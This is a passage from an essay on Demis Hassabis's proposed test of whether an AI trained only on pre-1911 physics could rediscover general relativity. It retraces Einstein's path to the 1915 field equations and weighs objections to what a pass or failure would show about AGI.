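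| October 2026, Kanchwala | Up to 1911 | General relativity | AGI | 2–3 years |

The July 2025 version is the hardest because the system has to come up with both special and general relativity, whereas with a 1911 cutoff it can read about special relativity. Hassabis has not explained why he changes the dates, and he is probably recalling the example slightly differently each time.

A more important difference is that Hassabis sometimes speaks of what people had written and sometimes of what Einstein knew. Einstein had also learned from seeing objects fall and trains move. Albergotti suggests that the ability AI lacks may depend on an understanding of the physical world, which a system could acquire from pictures and sound, and quotes Hassabis as saying "Imagination is a type of simulation." If so, a system trained only on text from before 1911 would lack something Einstein had, and there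 is not much film from that period to replace it. The 2025 preprint addresses this by letting the AI take in real or simulated sensory data. Hassabis's versions don't specify whether modern video would be allowed.

In all six versions of the test, an AI must produce a new theory rather than solve a problem someone else has set, as in a mathematics exam. Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a good hypothesis splits the possibilities roughly in two, so that scientists learn something useful whether it proves true or false. It must also be testable with current technology.

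### Did the bar move with the date?

At Davos in January 2026, according to heise, Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. By October he expected it in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, traces the new forecast to his interview with Ben Cohen of the *Wall Street Journal*. The latest date in his range had moved more than six years earlier, and the earliest date a little over two.

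That exaggerates the change, because his best guess stayed close to 2030 for most of this period. In July 2025 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, transcribed by Versolexis, he saw "a very good chance" of AGI within five years. When Stebbings asked whether that was closer than he had thought, he answered "Not really." His date in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* was "like 2030", and in May he told Axios much the same. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take a year, according to 澎湃新闻's Chinese report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Only the October forecast, when by Kanchwala's account he said "I'm updating nearer and nearer," puts AGI before 2030 if taken literally.

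Hassabis did not lower his standard for AGI as it came closer. His definition stayed the same, and the version of the test in circulation in October was the same as February's. He did not raise the standard as AI improved, either. In April 2025 he told Perrigo he was "pretty sure" AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize, but said this would not be enough, because an AGI should also be able to propose problems as interesting as those. When AI systems proved major theorems in 2026, he could therefore say that they fell short of AGI without changing his position.

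Hassabis may have relaxed the test in one respect, though he probably only abbreviated it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he wanted to see several feats in more than one field, including rediscovering relativity. He would also have checked the system on tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, and given a few hundred of the world's top experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. In Bengaluru he called rediscovering general relativity "a true test" of full AGI and left out the experts. Taken literally, that version is much easier to pass, but he was giving a short answer on stage and insisted on consistency in the same answer.

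Hassabis's view of other people's forecasts makes the October figure more striking. When Perrigo brought up Altman's and Amodei's timelines in 2025, Hassabis called them "ultra-short" and attributed them partly to companies watering down the definition of AGI, sometimes to raise money. Altman had forecast that AGI would arrive during Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029. Hassabis's new range begins a few months before that date, and he still uses the stricter definition.

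He must therefore believe that the technology is advancing faster than he expected. 澎湃新闻 names one reason, the progress of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs. It raised $2.1 billion in May and planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026. In the hardest cases, its software is reportedly more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins and potential drugs fit together. These are real achievements, but the software is specialized, as AlphaFold was. Its success is weak evidence that general intelligence is near and has almost no bearing on whether a machine that knew only the physics of 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

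## What was known in 1911 and what was still to be found

The historian Tilman Sauer (2004), in *Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity*, identifies three major steps towards general relativity: the equivalence principle in 1907, a mathematical description of gravity called the metric tensor in 1912, and the field equations in 1915. Einstein had already published the first, the idea from which the theory grew, so a system trained on everything in print up to 1911 could read it but would have to find the other two.

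### The physics in print

In Isaac Newton's law of gravity, published in 1687, the force between two bodies increases with their masses and decreases with the square of the distance between them. The law accounted for the motions of the planets almost perfectly, but it assumed that gravity acts instantly at any distance. Under the law, if the Sun vanished, the Earth would leave its orbit immediately, although sunlight would keep reaching the Earth for another eight minutes.

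James Clerk Maxwell's equations, from the 1860s, describe how an electric charge affects the electromagnetic field around it and how changes in that field spread at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second.

In 1905 Einstein assumed that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and that they all measure the same speed for light. It follows that a moving clock runs slow, that a moving rod shrinks along its direction of motion, and that two observers can disagree about whether distant events happened at the same time. In 1908 Hermann Minkowski, who had once taught Einstein mathematics, recast special relativity as geometry in four dimensions. Observers may disagree about the distance and the time between two events, but they agree on a combination of the two, the interval ds:

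ds² = c²dt² − dx² − dy² − dz²

Here dt is the time between two nearby events, dx, dy and dz are the distances between them in the three directions of space, and c is the speed of light. The formula resembles Pythagoras's theorem with some of the signs reversed. Minkowski's spacetime is flat, so the same formula holds everywhere in it, as Pythagoras's theorem does on a flat sheet of paper.

Newton's gravity acts instantly, which conflicts with special relativity. In that theory no influence can travel faster than light, and observers who disagree about which distant events are simultaneous cannot agree on when an instant pull arrives. Henri Poincaré and Minkowski had both proposed versions of Newton's law that avoided the conflict. A system with a 1911 cutoff could therefore read about the problem and two attempts to solve it.

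The mathematics of curved spaces already existed in 1911. Carl Friedrich Gauss had shown how to work out the curvature of a surface from measurements made within it, and in the 1850s Bernhard Riemann extended this to spaces with any number of dimensions. In 1901 Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita published a calculus for writing equations that keep the same form in any coordinates. Einstein did not know this calculus in 1911, but it would be in the training data of a system trained on the full record.

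Two measurements mattered most, and the first concerned falling bodies. A body's inertial mass is its resistance to being pushed, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls it. A hammer and a feather fall together in a vacuum because these two masses are equal, but Newton's theory gives no reason for the equality. In *LLMs can't jump*, a Google DeepMind paper on scientific discovery, Tom Zahavy (2026) credits the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös with confirming it to about one part in a billion. Einstein later recalled that he was convinced of the equality before he knew of Eötvös's experiments.

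The other concerned Mercury. Its orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so the perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves a little further round on each circuit. According to *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021), the pull of the other planets accounted for about 530 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), which left 45 unexplained, give or take 5. Some astronomers thought an unseen planet, Vulcan, was responsible. In his popular book *Relativity*, Einstein later dismissed all such explanations as improbable and invented for the purpose.

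Newtonian gravity was therefore not in crisis. A system that looked only for large errors in the theory's predictions would have found just one small discrepancy, which had been known for half a century and already had a tolerable explanation.

### The man falling off a roof

In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark asked Einstein for a review article on relativity, and Einstein had to decide how to treat gravity. Weinstein (2012), in *Einstein's Pathway to the Equivalence Principle 1905-1907*, recounts that Einstein first tried to extend special relativity to cover it, but the results conflicted with Galileo's law that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. Einstein suspected that this law was the key, and imagined a man falling from the roof of a house. Anything the man lets go of falls beside him, so in his immediate surroundings there is no gravity.

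Acceleration can also mimic gravity. A ball dropped in a closed cabin on the ground speeds up towards the floor, and it would do the same in a rocket far from any star if the rocket accelerated at the right rate. Einstein proposed that no experiment inside a small enough cabin, even one with light, could distinguish the two cases. This is the equivalence principle, which he later called his happiest thought.

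The equivalence principle let Einstein study gravity by studying acceleration. A ray of light that enters an accelerating rocket through one wall reaches the opposite wall slightly lower down, because the rocket has sped up in the meantime. The ray looks bent to the passengers, so gravity must bend light too. A similar argument shows that a clock on the floor runs slower than one on the ceiling. Einstein had drawn both conclusions by the end of 1907, but he thought the bending was too small to detect on Earth.

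In June 1911 he returned to the subject because he had realised that astronomers could look for the effect near the Sun. His paper, *On the Influence of Gravitation on the Propagation of Light* (1911), appeared on 1 September. Clocks run slower near the Sun, so by the time of a distant clock, light travels more slowly there. The side of a light wave nearer the Sun lags behind the other side, and the wave swings towards the Sun, much as light changes direction on entering glass. Einstein added up the turning along the whole path and got an angle of

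2GM / (c²R)

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass and R the distance at which the ray passes the Sun's centre. For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.48 kilometres. Twice that, divided by the Sun's radius of 696,000 kilometres, is 4.24 millionths of a radian, or 0.875 arcseconds. That is the apparent width of a small coin almost five kilometres away. Einstein (1911) rounded the angle to 4 millionths and gave 0.83 arcseconds. He asked astronomers to check it during a total eclipse, when stars close to the Sun become visible.

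Johann Soldner had calculated practically the same deflection as Einstein in 1801, from Newton's law, by treating light as a stream of particles. A system that predicted 0.875 arcseconds would therefore not have gone beyond what was already published. The correct figure is exactly twice as large, but no measurement was available to show the error. The First World War stopped the astronomer Erwin Freundlich's eclipse expedition of 1914, according to Michigan State University's lecture notes *Gravitation bending of light*.

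### Gravity as geometry

Einstein's theory of early 1912 still described gravity at each point with a single number, the local speed of light. Thinking about a spinning disc showed him that one number was not enough. By the equivalence principle, the outward pull on the disc should count as gravity. But measuring rods laid along the rim shrink, since they move lengthwise, while rods laid along a diameter do not. More rods fit round the rim than would fit if the disc were at rest, so the circumference divided by the diameter is more than π. Ordinary geometry fails on the disc, which suggested that it might fail wherever there is gravity.

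Soon after he moved from Prague to Zurich in August 1912, Einstein saw how to use this. He replaced Minkowski's formula for the interval with a more general one:

ds² = Σ g<sub>μν</sub> dx<sub>μ</sub> dx<sub>ν</sub>

The labels μ and ν each stand for any of the four coordinates, three of space and one of time, and Σ means adding up all the combinations. The coefficients g<sub>μν</sub> form the metric tensor. It has ten different coefficients, which can vary from place to place.

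In an atlas, a degree of longitude represents about 111 kilometres at the equator but only 56 at the latitude of Oslo. Someone who had never seen a globe could work out from a full list of such conversion factors that the Earth's surface is curved. The metric tensor gives the equivalent conversion factors for spacetime. In Einstein's theory it also represents gravity, because it determines which paths through spacetime are the straightest.

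The historian and philosopher of physics John Norton places the great transition in Einstein's search between the late summer of 1912 and early 1913, when Einstein connected gravity with curved geometry and began looking for equations. A system with a 1911 cutoff would have to make the same connection. It could draw on Minkowski's geometric version of special relativity, Riemann's description of curved spaces of any dimension, and a puzzle about rotating bodies that Paul Ehrenfest published in 1909, but nobody had yet combined them.

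### The mistake that cost three years

Einstein still needed an equation to determine the ten coefficients from the matter present. He took the problem to Marcel Grossmann, a friend from his student days who had become professor of geometry in Zurich. Grossmann searched the literature and found the work of Riemann, Ricci and Levi-Civita. That October, Einstein wrote that "never before in my life have I troubled myself over anything so much".

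A notebook of Einstein's from that winter shows what they tried. Riemann had constructed a quantity, now called the Riemann tensor, that measures curvature completely. A simpler quantity derived from it, the Ricci tensor, has ten components, as many as the quantity that describes matter and energy, so the natural guess was that the two are proportional. This guess is correct for empty space, and where there is matter it differs from the final equations by a single term.

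The equations also had to reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak, and Einstein concluded that they did not. He had assumed that in a weak, unchanging field only one of the ten coefficients varies from place to place, the one that governs the rate of clocks. In general relativity the coefficients that govern distances vary as well. Norton thinks this assumption was enough to defeat any attempt to recover Newton's law in the modern way, but he leaves open whether it directly caused Einstein to give up.

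Einstein's 1911 calculation included the slowing of clocks near the Sun but left out the curvature of space, which was easy to overlook because it hardly affects the planets. In one second the Earth moves 30 kilometres through space, whereas a second of time counts in the interval as 300,000 kilometres, so the slowing of clocks affects the Earth's motion far more than the curvature of space does. Light travels 300,000 kilometres in that second, so the two effects bend it equally, and the 1911 figure was therefore half the correct one. With both included, the deflection at the edge of the Sun is 4GM/(c²R), or 1.75 arcseconds. Dyson, Eddington and Davidson tested this at the eclipse of May 1919, and their results supported the larger value.

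In the notebook, Einstein also wrote down and rejected a second set of equations, almost the same as those he published on 4 November 1915. Historians disagree about why he rejected them. To compare such equations with Newton's, a physicist has to choose suitable coordinates. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, argue that Einstein treated this choice as a permanent part of the theory, which then gave the wrong result for a rotating observer. Norton thinks Einstein knew the choice was free but gave coordinate systems a physical reality that they lack. On either account, Einstein had adequate mathematics but misunderstood what it meant.

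In June 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a different theory, which historians call the *Entwurf* theory after the German word for "draft" in the paper's title. It had the metric tensor and the correct law of motion for falling bodies. But its field equations had no clear geometric meaning and kept their form only in certain coordinates. Einstein had wanted equations that keep their form in all coordinates, a property called general covariance.

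That August Einstein persuaded himself that general covariance, the requirement that the equations hold in all coordinates, was impossible. His "hole argument" concerns a region of spacetime with no matter in it. If the equations held in all coordinates, one could take a solution, rearrange the field inside the hole without changing anything outside it, and get another solution for the same matter. The matter would then seem not to determine what happens in the hole. Einstein later saw that the two solutions describe the same events with different labels, because every meeting of particles or light rays is the same in both, and nothing else can be observed.

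### November 1915

In spring 1915, Levi-Civita found a fault in Einstein's derivation of the *Entwurf* theory's equations. In *To Arnold Sommerfeld* (1915), a letter of 28 November, Einstein gave three reasons for dropping the equations: they did not hold for a rotating observer, they made Mercury's perihelion advance 18 arcseconds a century instead of 45, and his proof that they were the only possible equations was wrong. He could have discovered the problem with rotation two years earlier, but according to Sauer he had made trivial algebra mistakes that happened to give the answer he wanted.

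He then submitted a paper to the Prussian Academy on each of four successive Thursdays. In *On the General Theory of Relativity* (1915), on 4 November, he returned to equations based on Riemann's work, which he said he had abandoned "with a heavy heart" three years before. They held in a wide class of coordinates but not in all. On 11 November he made them fully general by supposing that all matter is electromagnetic in origin. On the 18th he calculated Mercury's orbit. On the 25th, in *The Field Equations of Gravitation* (1915), he dropped the supposition about matter and added one term instead. The result, in modern notation and with the left side, G<sub>μν</sub>, written out in full, is

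R<sub>μν</sub> − ½ g<sub>μν</sub> R = (8πG/c⁴) T<sub>μν</sub>

R<sub>μν</sub> is the Ricci tensor, which describes how curvature makes a small cloud of freely falling particles begin to shrink or swell. R is a single number for the overall curvature at a point, obtained by combining the Ricci tensor's components. The metric tensor g<sub>μν</sub> appears on its own and within R<sub>μν</sub> and R, which depend on how it changes from place to place. T<sub>μν</sub> describes energy, momentum, pressure and stress. The factor 8πG/c⁴ is about 2 × 10⁻⁴³ in standard units, so even an enormous amount of matter produces only slight curvature. μ and ν each stand for four coordinates, and the line contains ten separate equations.

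Einstein (1915) put the extra term on the other side, with the matter:

R<sub>μν</sub> = −κ (T<sub>μν</sub> − ½ g<sub>μν</sub> T)

T is a single number that summarises T<sub>μν</sub>, and κ is the constant. The minus sign comes from Einstein's convention for measuring curvature, and the two versions are equivalent. With the T term, the conservation of energy and momentum follows from the equations without restricting the coordinates. In the letter to Sommerfeld (1915), he admitted that he and Grossmann had considered the same equations without this term three years earlier and had rejected them in error.

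Janssen and Renn think Einstein's later account of how he found the equations is highly misleading. He said that only mathematics, the demand for general covariance, could have led him to them. If that were so, a machine might find them by listing the simplest covariant equations and checking each one. In Janssen and Renn's reconstruction, he kept most of the framework of the *Entwurf* theory, which he had modelled on electromagnetism, and changed its definition of the gravitational field. He had used one rate of change of the metric where he needed a combination of three, an error he called "a fateful prejudice". They concede that the documents do not settle whether he returned to Riemann's mathematics before or after this change. But he needed the mathematics to know that the equations would hold in enough coordinates, and the physics to know that they conserved energy. A machine that searched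 only for elegant equations would still have to recognise which of them described gravity.

### Mercury's 43 arcseconds

In general relativity the orbit of a planet turns, on each circuit, by an extra

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here a is half the length of the ellipse and e is its eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a very long ellipse. For Mercury, a is 57.9 million kilometres and e is 0.206, so a(1 − e²) is 55.5 million kilometres. The numerator is 6π times 1.48 kilometres, or about 27.8 kilometres. Dividing gives 0.50 millionths of a radian, or 0.1035 arcseconds, per orbit. Mercury orbits the Sun 415 times a century, so the total over a century is 43 arcseconds.

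Einstein could not have tuned the theory to get the answer, because the formula has nothing to adjust and the Sun's mass and Mercury's orbit were both known. He said the result gave him heart palpitations.

Einstein did the calculation in days because he had done most of it before. In June 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso had worked out Mercury's orbit in the *Entwurf* theory. They first got 1,821 arcseconds, because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy and its mass enters the formula squared. The theory actually predicts 18 arcseconds, 5/12 of what the later theory predicts. Einstein did not publish the result and believed the *Entwurf* theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn call this perfectly rational, since the theory still explained part of the gap and something else might have explained the rest. Mercury was therefore a weaker guide than its famous agreement with the later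 theory suggests.

| Theory | Bending of light at the Sun's edge | Extra turning of Mercury's orbit per century |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, with light as particles | 0.875″ | 0″ |
| Nordström, 1913 | 0″ | −7″ |
| *Entwurf*, 1913 | 0.875″ | 18″ |
| General relativity, 1915 | 1.75″ | 43″ |
| Observation, as of 1911 | none | 45″ ± 5″ |

Mercury's orbit is the only observation in the table that a system with a 1911 cutoff could use, and it favours general relativity over the other three theories. The system could use it to check a theory it had already found, but not to find general relativity, because the orbit's unexplained precession is a single number, 43 arcseconds per century, which many formulas would give.

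### Others who worked on the problem

Several able people had access to the same published work as Einstein. The German physicist Max Abraham took up Einstein's idea that the speed of light varies with gravity and published his own theory in 1912. Its equations fitted special relativity only in a loosely defined sense, and the theory could hardly be made consistent. Sauer credits Abraham with showing Einstein how powerful the four-dimensional approach could be.

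Gunnar Nordström, in Helsinki, had more success. He kept Minkowski's flat spacetime and a constant speed of light, described gravity by one number at each point, and by 1913 had a consistent theory in which all bodies fall in the same way. The theory predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn slightly in the wrong direction, but Newton's theory was also wrong about Mercury. In 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that Nordström's theory could also be written in terms of curved spacetime. It was simpler than general relativity and reasonable on the evidence of 1911, so a cautious machine given that evidence might well have settled on it.

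The mathematician David Hilbert started much closer to the final theory. He heard Einstein lecture on the *Entwurf* theory in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, and on 20 November he presented field equations of his own, five days before Einstein presented the final ones. Hilbert appeared to have found the equations first until the page proofs of his paper came to light in the late 1990s. Janssen and Renn report that the equations in the proofs were not generally covariant, because Hilbert still accepted the hole argument, and that he removed the restriction before the paper appeared in March 1916.

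Abraham and Nordström are the closest human equivalents to an AI taking the 1911 version of the Einstein test, and neither proposed that gravity is curved spacetime. Two people are a small sample, and Einstein's later papers soon influenced everyone in the field, but their work suggests that the rest of general relativity did not follow easily from the equivalence principle. Hilbert's work suggests that once Einstein had introduced the metric tensor and stated the requirements for the equations, an exceptional mathematician could nearly complete the theory in five months.

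*History* (Janssen and Renn, 2015), an article in *Nature*, describes how Einstein's friends and junior colleagues contributed to general relativity. A machine would not have Grossmann and Besso to help it, but it would already have read the books that Grossmann had to look for, and it would probably not overestimate the Sun's mass by a factor of ten.

### How the cutoff changes the task

A system with a 1911 cutoff would not need to think of the man falling off the roof, because Einstein had already done so and had published the equivalence principle, its consequences for clocks and a worked example with light. The system would still have to realise that gravity is geometry, express it with the metric tensor and find the field equations, which is a great deal to ask. But this version of the test supplies the most important founding assumption, and Zahavy thinks that arriving at such assumptions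 is the hardest part of discovery.

The month of the cutoff matters less than the year. A cutoff at the start of 1911 would remove the paper on light and its figure of 0.83 arcseconds, but the equivalence principle would remain in the 1907 review, published in January 1908.

With a cutoff at the end of 1906, the system could read about special relativity but not about the equivalence principle or Minkowski's spacetime. It would know that all bodies fall alike, as physicists had known since Galileo, but it would have to recognize this fact as a clue. That is a much harder task, because no failed prediction pointed to it. Einstein noticed the clue only when the obvious way of extending special relativity did not work. The system would also have to turn relativity into four-dimensional geometry by itself, although that might be easier, since Minkowski did it within three years of Einstein's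 paper and without new experiments.

A 1901 cutoff would remove special relativity as well. To reach general relativity from there, a system would have to repeat almost all of Einstein's work on space, time and gravity. In May 2026, however, Hassabis paired that cutoff with special relativity alone. The mathematics for that task is far simpler, and Einstein's 1905 paper needs little more than ordinary calculus. There was also more experimental evidence. Physicists thought light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had tried to detect the Earth's motion through it and found none. Hendrik Lorentz had explained the result by supposing that objects shrink as they move through the ether.

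Djajadikerta points out in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that Lorentz's and Einstein's theories at first explained the known data about equally well. A system could therefore account for every experiment and still keep the ether. To find special relativity, it would have to give up the idea that all observers share the same time, with little reason to do so except that the resulting theory is simpler.

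The 1901 version therefore mainly tests whether a system can discard an assumption nearly everyone shares, while the 1911 version tests whether it can build a difficult theory from a principle someone else has supplied. A 1906 cutoff with general relativity as the target would test both, and would remove only five more years of text than the version Hassabis described in Bengaluru.

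## What passing or failing would show

Hassabis has never explained why finding general relativity would make a system a full AGI. His reasoning was probably something like this:

1. The training data do not contain general relativity.
2. A system that states the theory correctly therefore cannot be recalling it.
3. It must have worked the theory out, which takes creativity of Einstein's kind.
4. A system with creativity of that kind is a full AGI.

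Premise 1 depends on how carefully the testers prepare the text, because later knowledge can leak into it through misdated pages and modern editions. Even with perfectly clean text, the rest of the argument has problems, the worst of which concern premise 4. The argument also applies only to systems that pass, so to conclude that a system that fails is not an AGI, Hassabis needs a separate premise that every full AGI would pass.

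### Could a pass be recall?

The pseudonymous Substack writer Nova, in another essay titled *The Einstein Test*, calls the proposal "a lookup table wearing a lab coat". A lookup table is a stored list of questions and their answers, and one that paired "physics before 1911" with "general relativity" would pass the test without understanding anything. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point about the Turing test in 1981, when he imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and reads out the next line.

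Somebody has to fill in the lookup table, though, as Block's imaginary programmers do by writing out all the conversations beforehand. Nobody in 1911 could have written the entry for general relativity, so a system that has it must have got it from a later source, and the testers must have failed to keep later material out of the training data. The lookup table is therefore an objection to premise 1, and premise 2 is hard to deny if the data are clean.

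Nova also makes a better objection to premise 3, comparing the field equations to the product of a chemical reaction. Einstein reached them through physical intuition, philosophical commitments, Grossmann's help and years of mistakes. A machine might instead search for the mathematical structure that best fitted the anomalies in the physics of 1911. It could find the same equations without understanding space and time any differently, and an examiner who saw only the equations could not tell how the machine had found them.

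Mercury's orbit was the only relevant anomaly to fit, however, so a machine that arrived at general relativity must have used something besides fit, such as the equivalence principle or a preference for simple laws. Examiners could also question the machine. They could ask how a gyroscope in orbit would drift, or how much energy two circling stars would lose to gravitational waves, and no book from 1911 has the answers. (In 1936 Einstein briefly convinced himself that gravitational waves do not exist, so the examiners should not be too strict.)

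Nova would reply that questioning a system only produces more output, and that nobody can ever see what goes on inside it. But both points also apply to Einstein, who, as Nova concedes, could not fully reconstruct his own discovery. Hassabis defines AGI by the capabilities a system can "exhibit", so his definition does not require seeing inside it.

### Ten thousand guesses

A system that has never read the theory might still guess it, in which case premise 3 is false. Computers can guess a great many times. Suppose that whenever a system proposes a theory of gravity, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the proposal is general relativity. (This figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one.) A single try will almost always fail. The chance that 10,000 tries all fail is

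0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. The system will almost certainly have written down general relativity, probably around ten times, along with some 9,990 wrong theories.

If an examiner picks the right theory out of the system's proposals, the examiner has done the hard part, using knowledge from a century of textbooks. To deserve the credit, the system has to pick it out using only the physics of 1911. It could discard theories that failed to reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak, or that turned Mercury's orbit the wrong way. Suppose there are about 10 correct proposals and 10,000 wrong ones, and these checks keep nine in ten of the correct ones and one in a hundred of the wrong ones. That leaves about 9 correct proposals and 100 wrong ones, so a system that chose among them at random would be right only 8% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, it would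 need checks that let through one wrong theory in 10,000. Einstein himself chose wrongly in 1913, when he settled on the *Entwurf* theory, and he kept it for more than two years.

虎嗅网's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026), a Chinese essay on the version of the test with a 1901 cutoff, predicts that AI would fail at choosing the right hypothesis. An AI could list dozens of ways to reconcile Newton's mechanics with Maxwell's equations, and one might be that the ether does not exist. But it would have no grounds for choosing that idea when nearly every physicist it had read assumed the ether existed. The essay offers no experiment to support this, but it is right that producing a hypothesis and choosing it are different abilities.

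*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) makes a related point using a sketch that Einstein sent his friend Maurice Solovine in 1952, in which an intuitive jump leads from experience to the axioms of a theory. Every step in the sketch produces candidate ideas and requires a judgement about which ones to rely on. Proof-checking software cannot make that judgement, because it confirms only that a conclusion follows from the definitions it is given. Nordström's theory of gravity was consistent, so it could have passed such a check even though it was wrong.

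*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan wants people to judge AI systems by the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as by the accuracy of their predictions. A system could apply the same standards to its own proposals, although the standards can conflict. On simplicity alone, it might well choose Nordström's theory of gravity over Einstein's, because Nordström's describes gravity with one number at each point in spacetime and Einstein's uses ten.

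Testers should therefore accept only one answer from each system. Even then, a pass might be luck, and how much it should count depends partly on how many systems they tried. Suppose they initially think there is a 1% chance that a system has the real ability, and that a system with the ability would pass half the time, while one without it would pass by luck once in 1,000 attempts. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, one pass would raise the chance of real ability to 83%. A second pass, on an unrelated discovery, would raise it above 99.9%. But if a developer ran 100 copies of the system and announced only that one had passed, the chance would be about 10%, because 100 copies without the ability would produce at least one pass nearly 10% of the time.

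Limiting the number of attempts may seem unfair, because humanity had many. When Einstein began, the world had perhaps a thousand academic physicists, most with access to much the same facts, and one of them found the theory. A fair test would let a system make any number of attempts in private and then submit one.

### Einstein's kind of creativity

*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes a version of the test with special relativity as the target and a cutoff of 1905, and calls it "a kind of scientific Turing test". The core objection, according to the paper, is that language models recombine what they have read, whereas special relativity required abandoning the concepts of the day. If this is right, language models will fail, and the test will have measured what Hassabis wants it to measure. If one passed, critics would have to accept either that it had done more than recombine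 or that recombination was enough to arrive at special relativity.

For general relativity, they could reasonably argue the latter. The theory combines the equivalence principle, Minkowski's geometry and Riemann's mathematics, all in print by the end of 1911. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished between combining familiar ideas, exploring what a set of rules allows and changing the rules. AlphaGo's Move 37 was exploration. General relativity changed the rules because it gave up flat spacetime, but a good part of Einstein's route to it was combination. A machine that took a similar route would have done much of what Einstein did from 1912 onwards, and it would be odd to deny it the same credit.

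Critics might still deny that an AI that passed was creative. Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, an essay on Zahavy's paper, observes that sceptics used to say AI could not reason, and now that it has solved problems that stumped leading mathematicians, they say they meant something else by reasoning. "Creativity" is at least as easy to redefine, so testers would do well to write down what counts as creative before they run the test.

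Leslie thinks Einstein was set apart by his deep conviction that the universe is a unified whole. In Leslie's view, Einstein was not obviously more intelligent than Max Planck or Niels Bohr, but this conviction kept him from accepting that gravity and electromagnetism worked in completely different ways. Leslie writes that such convictions "operate like search heuristics", meaning that they help a scientist decide where to look when the data offer no guidance. He suspects that this gift is rarer than intelligence and, for now, uniquely human.

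Leslie compares Einstein with Winston Churchill, whose obstinacy served him well against Hitler but also led to the disaster at Gallipoli. Einstein's conviction misled him too, keeping him at work for some thirty years on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism that never succeeded. Conviction explains why he persisted, but not why he was right in 1915. If persistence is what matters, a machine could persist without passion by following a rule to keep working on an unpopular idea. Leslie's account counts more strongly against premise 4, because if Einstein's gift was something other than intelligence, sharing it would not show that a machine was generally intelligent.

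A pass would also require fewer scientific skills than it might seem to. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) does not evaluate Hassabis's test, but takes its premise to be that a system would have to go through "the full chain of observation, induction, systematization, prediction, and review". A system with a 1911 cutoff would not have to observe anything, because Eötvös had already compared inertial and gravitational mass and astronomers had measured Mercury's orbit. It would make predictions and review them only if the examiners required it, which they should, because Einstein's calculation for Mercury was his best evidence that he had the right equations.

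### The examiner already knows the question

An examiner who asks a system for a new theory of gravity has already chosen the problem. Physicists in 1911 had to choose for themselves, and most worked on other problems. That autumn, many leading physicists met in Brussels at the first Solvay Conference to discuss radiation and quanta. Ernest Rutherford had just proposed that atoms have a nucleus, and Heike Kamerlingh Onnes had discovered superconductivity. A talented system that could work on anything would have had good reasons not to choose gravity. Planck reportedly advised Einstein against working on it, saying that he would not succeed and that nobody would believe him if he did.

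Several commentators think that choosing the question is the real achievement, so a system that only answers one falls short of premise 3. Wolf wanted AI to be less like a straight-A student and more like "a B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed". 张 suggests that an AI may find an answer easily, and that the hard part is asking the question worth pursuing before any answer exists. 虎嗅网's essay adds that an AI takes its goals from outside and stops when the task is over, whereas a scientist who finds a theory unsatisfying keeps thinking about it. Deutsch goes furthest in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Responding to Altman's quantum gravity proposal, he argues that nobody can test for AGI as they would test a piece of software, because human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations".

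But Einstein did not come up with the question entirely on his own, since Stark's request for a review article led him to take up gravity in 1907. The conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity was in print by 1911, so an examiner who asks a system to resolve it tells the system little more than that the problem is a good one to pick. Deutsch's objection is stronger if the cutoff is the end of 1906, before Einstein had noticed that falling bodies were the clue to the problem.

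A more specific prompt would give away far more. In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock proved a theorem about four-dimensional theories that describe gravity by the metric tensor alone. If their field equations contain nothing beyond second derivatives (rates of change of rates of change), hold in all coordinates and conserve energy and momentum, they must be Einstein's equations, possibly with the constant term he added in 1917. If an examiner told the system to use the metric tensor and listed those conditions, the system would only have to solve a hard mathematical problem.

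Hindsight can also get in during training. In IISc's transcript, Rangarajan suggests that an AI might acquire scientific taste as a doctoral student does, through constant feedback from a master scientist. He thinks the usual method, in which many people rate a model's answers, averages out their preferences and produces nothing very interesting. His idea may be a good one for AI in general, but it would invalidate the Einstein test, because every living physicist has learned about general relativity. A mentor who praised the system's geometrical ideas and showed little interest in its ether theories would be teaching it the answer without mentioning it.

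Nova would avoid the problem by asking for a discovery that nobody has made yet. The essay says that such a test may be impossible, because people recognise a scientific revolution only once it is over. This is too pessimistic. Astronomers tested Einstein's prediction about starlight within four years of his final equations, and a computer can check the first proof of a theorem. A new physical theory needs to make a prediction that existing theories do not, and somebody has to be able to do the experiment. The wait for a result could be very long, however, whereas examiners can mark a theory from 1915 in an afternoon.

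### Passing without being an AGI

A system could find general relativity, pick it out from thousands of alternatives, then do as well with another discovery, and still fall short of Hassabis's definition of AGI, which requires all human cognitive capabilities.

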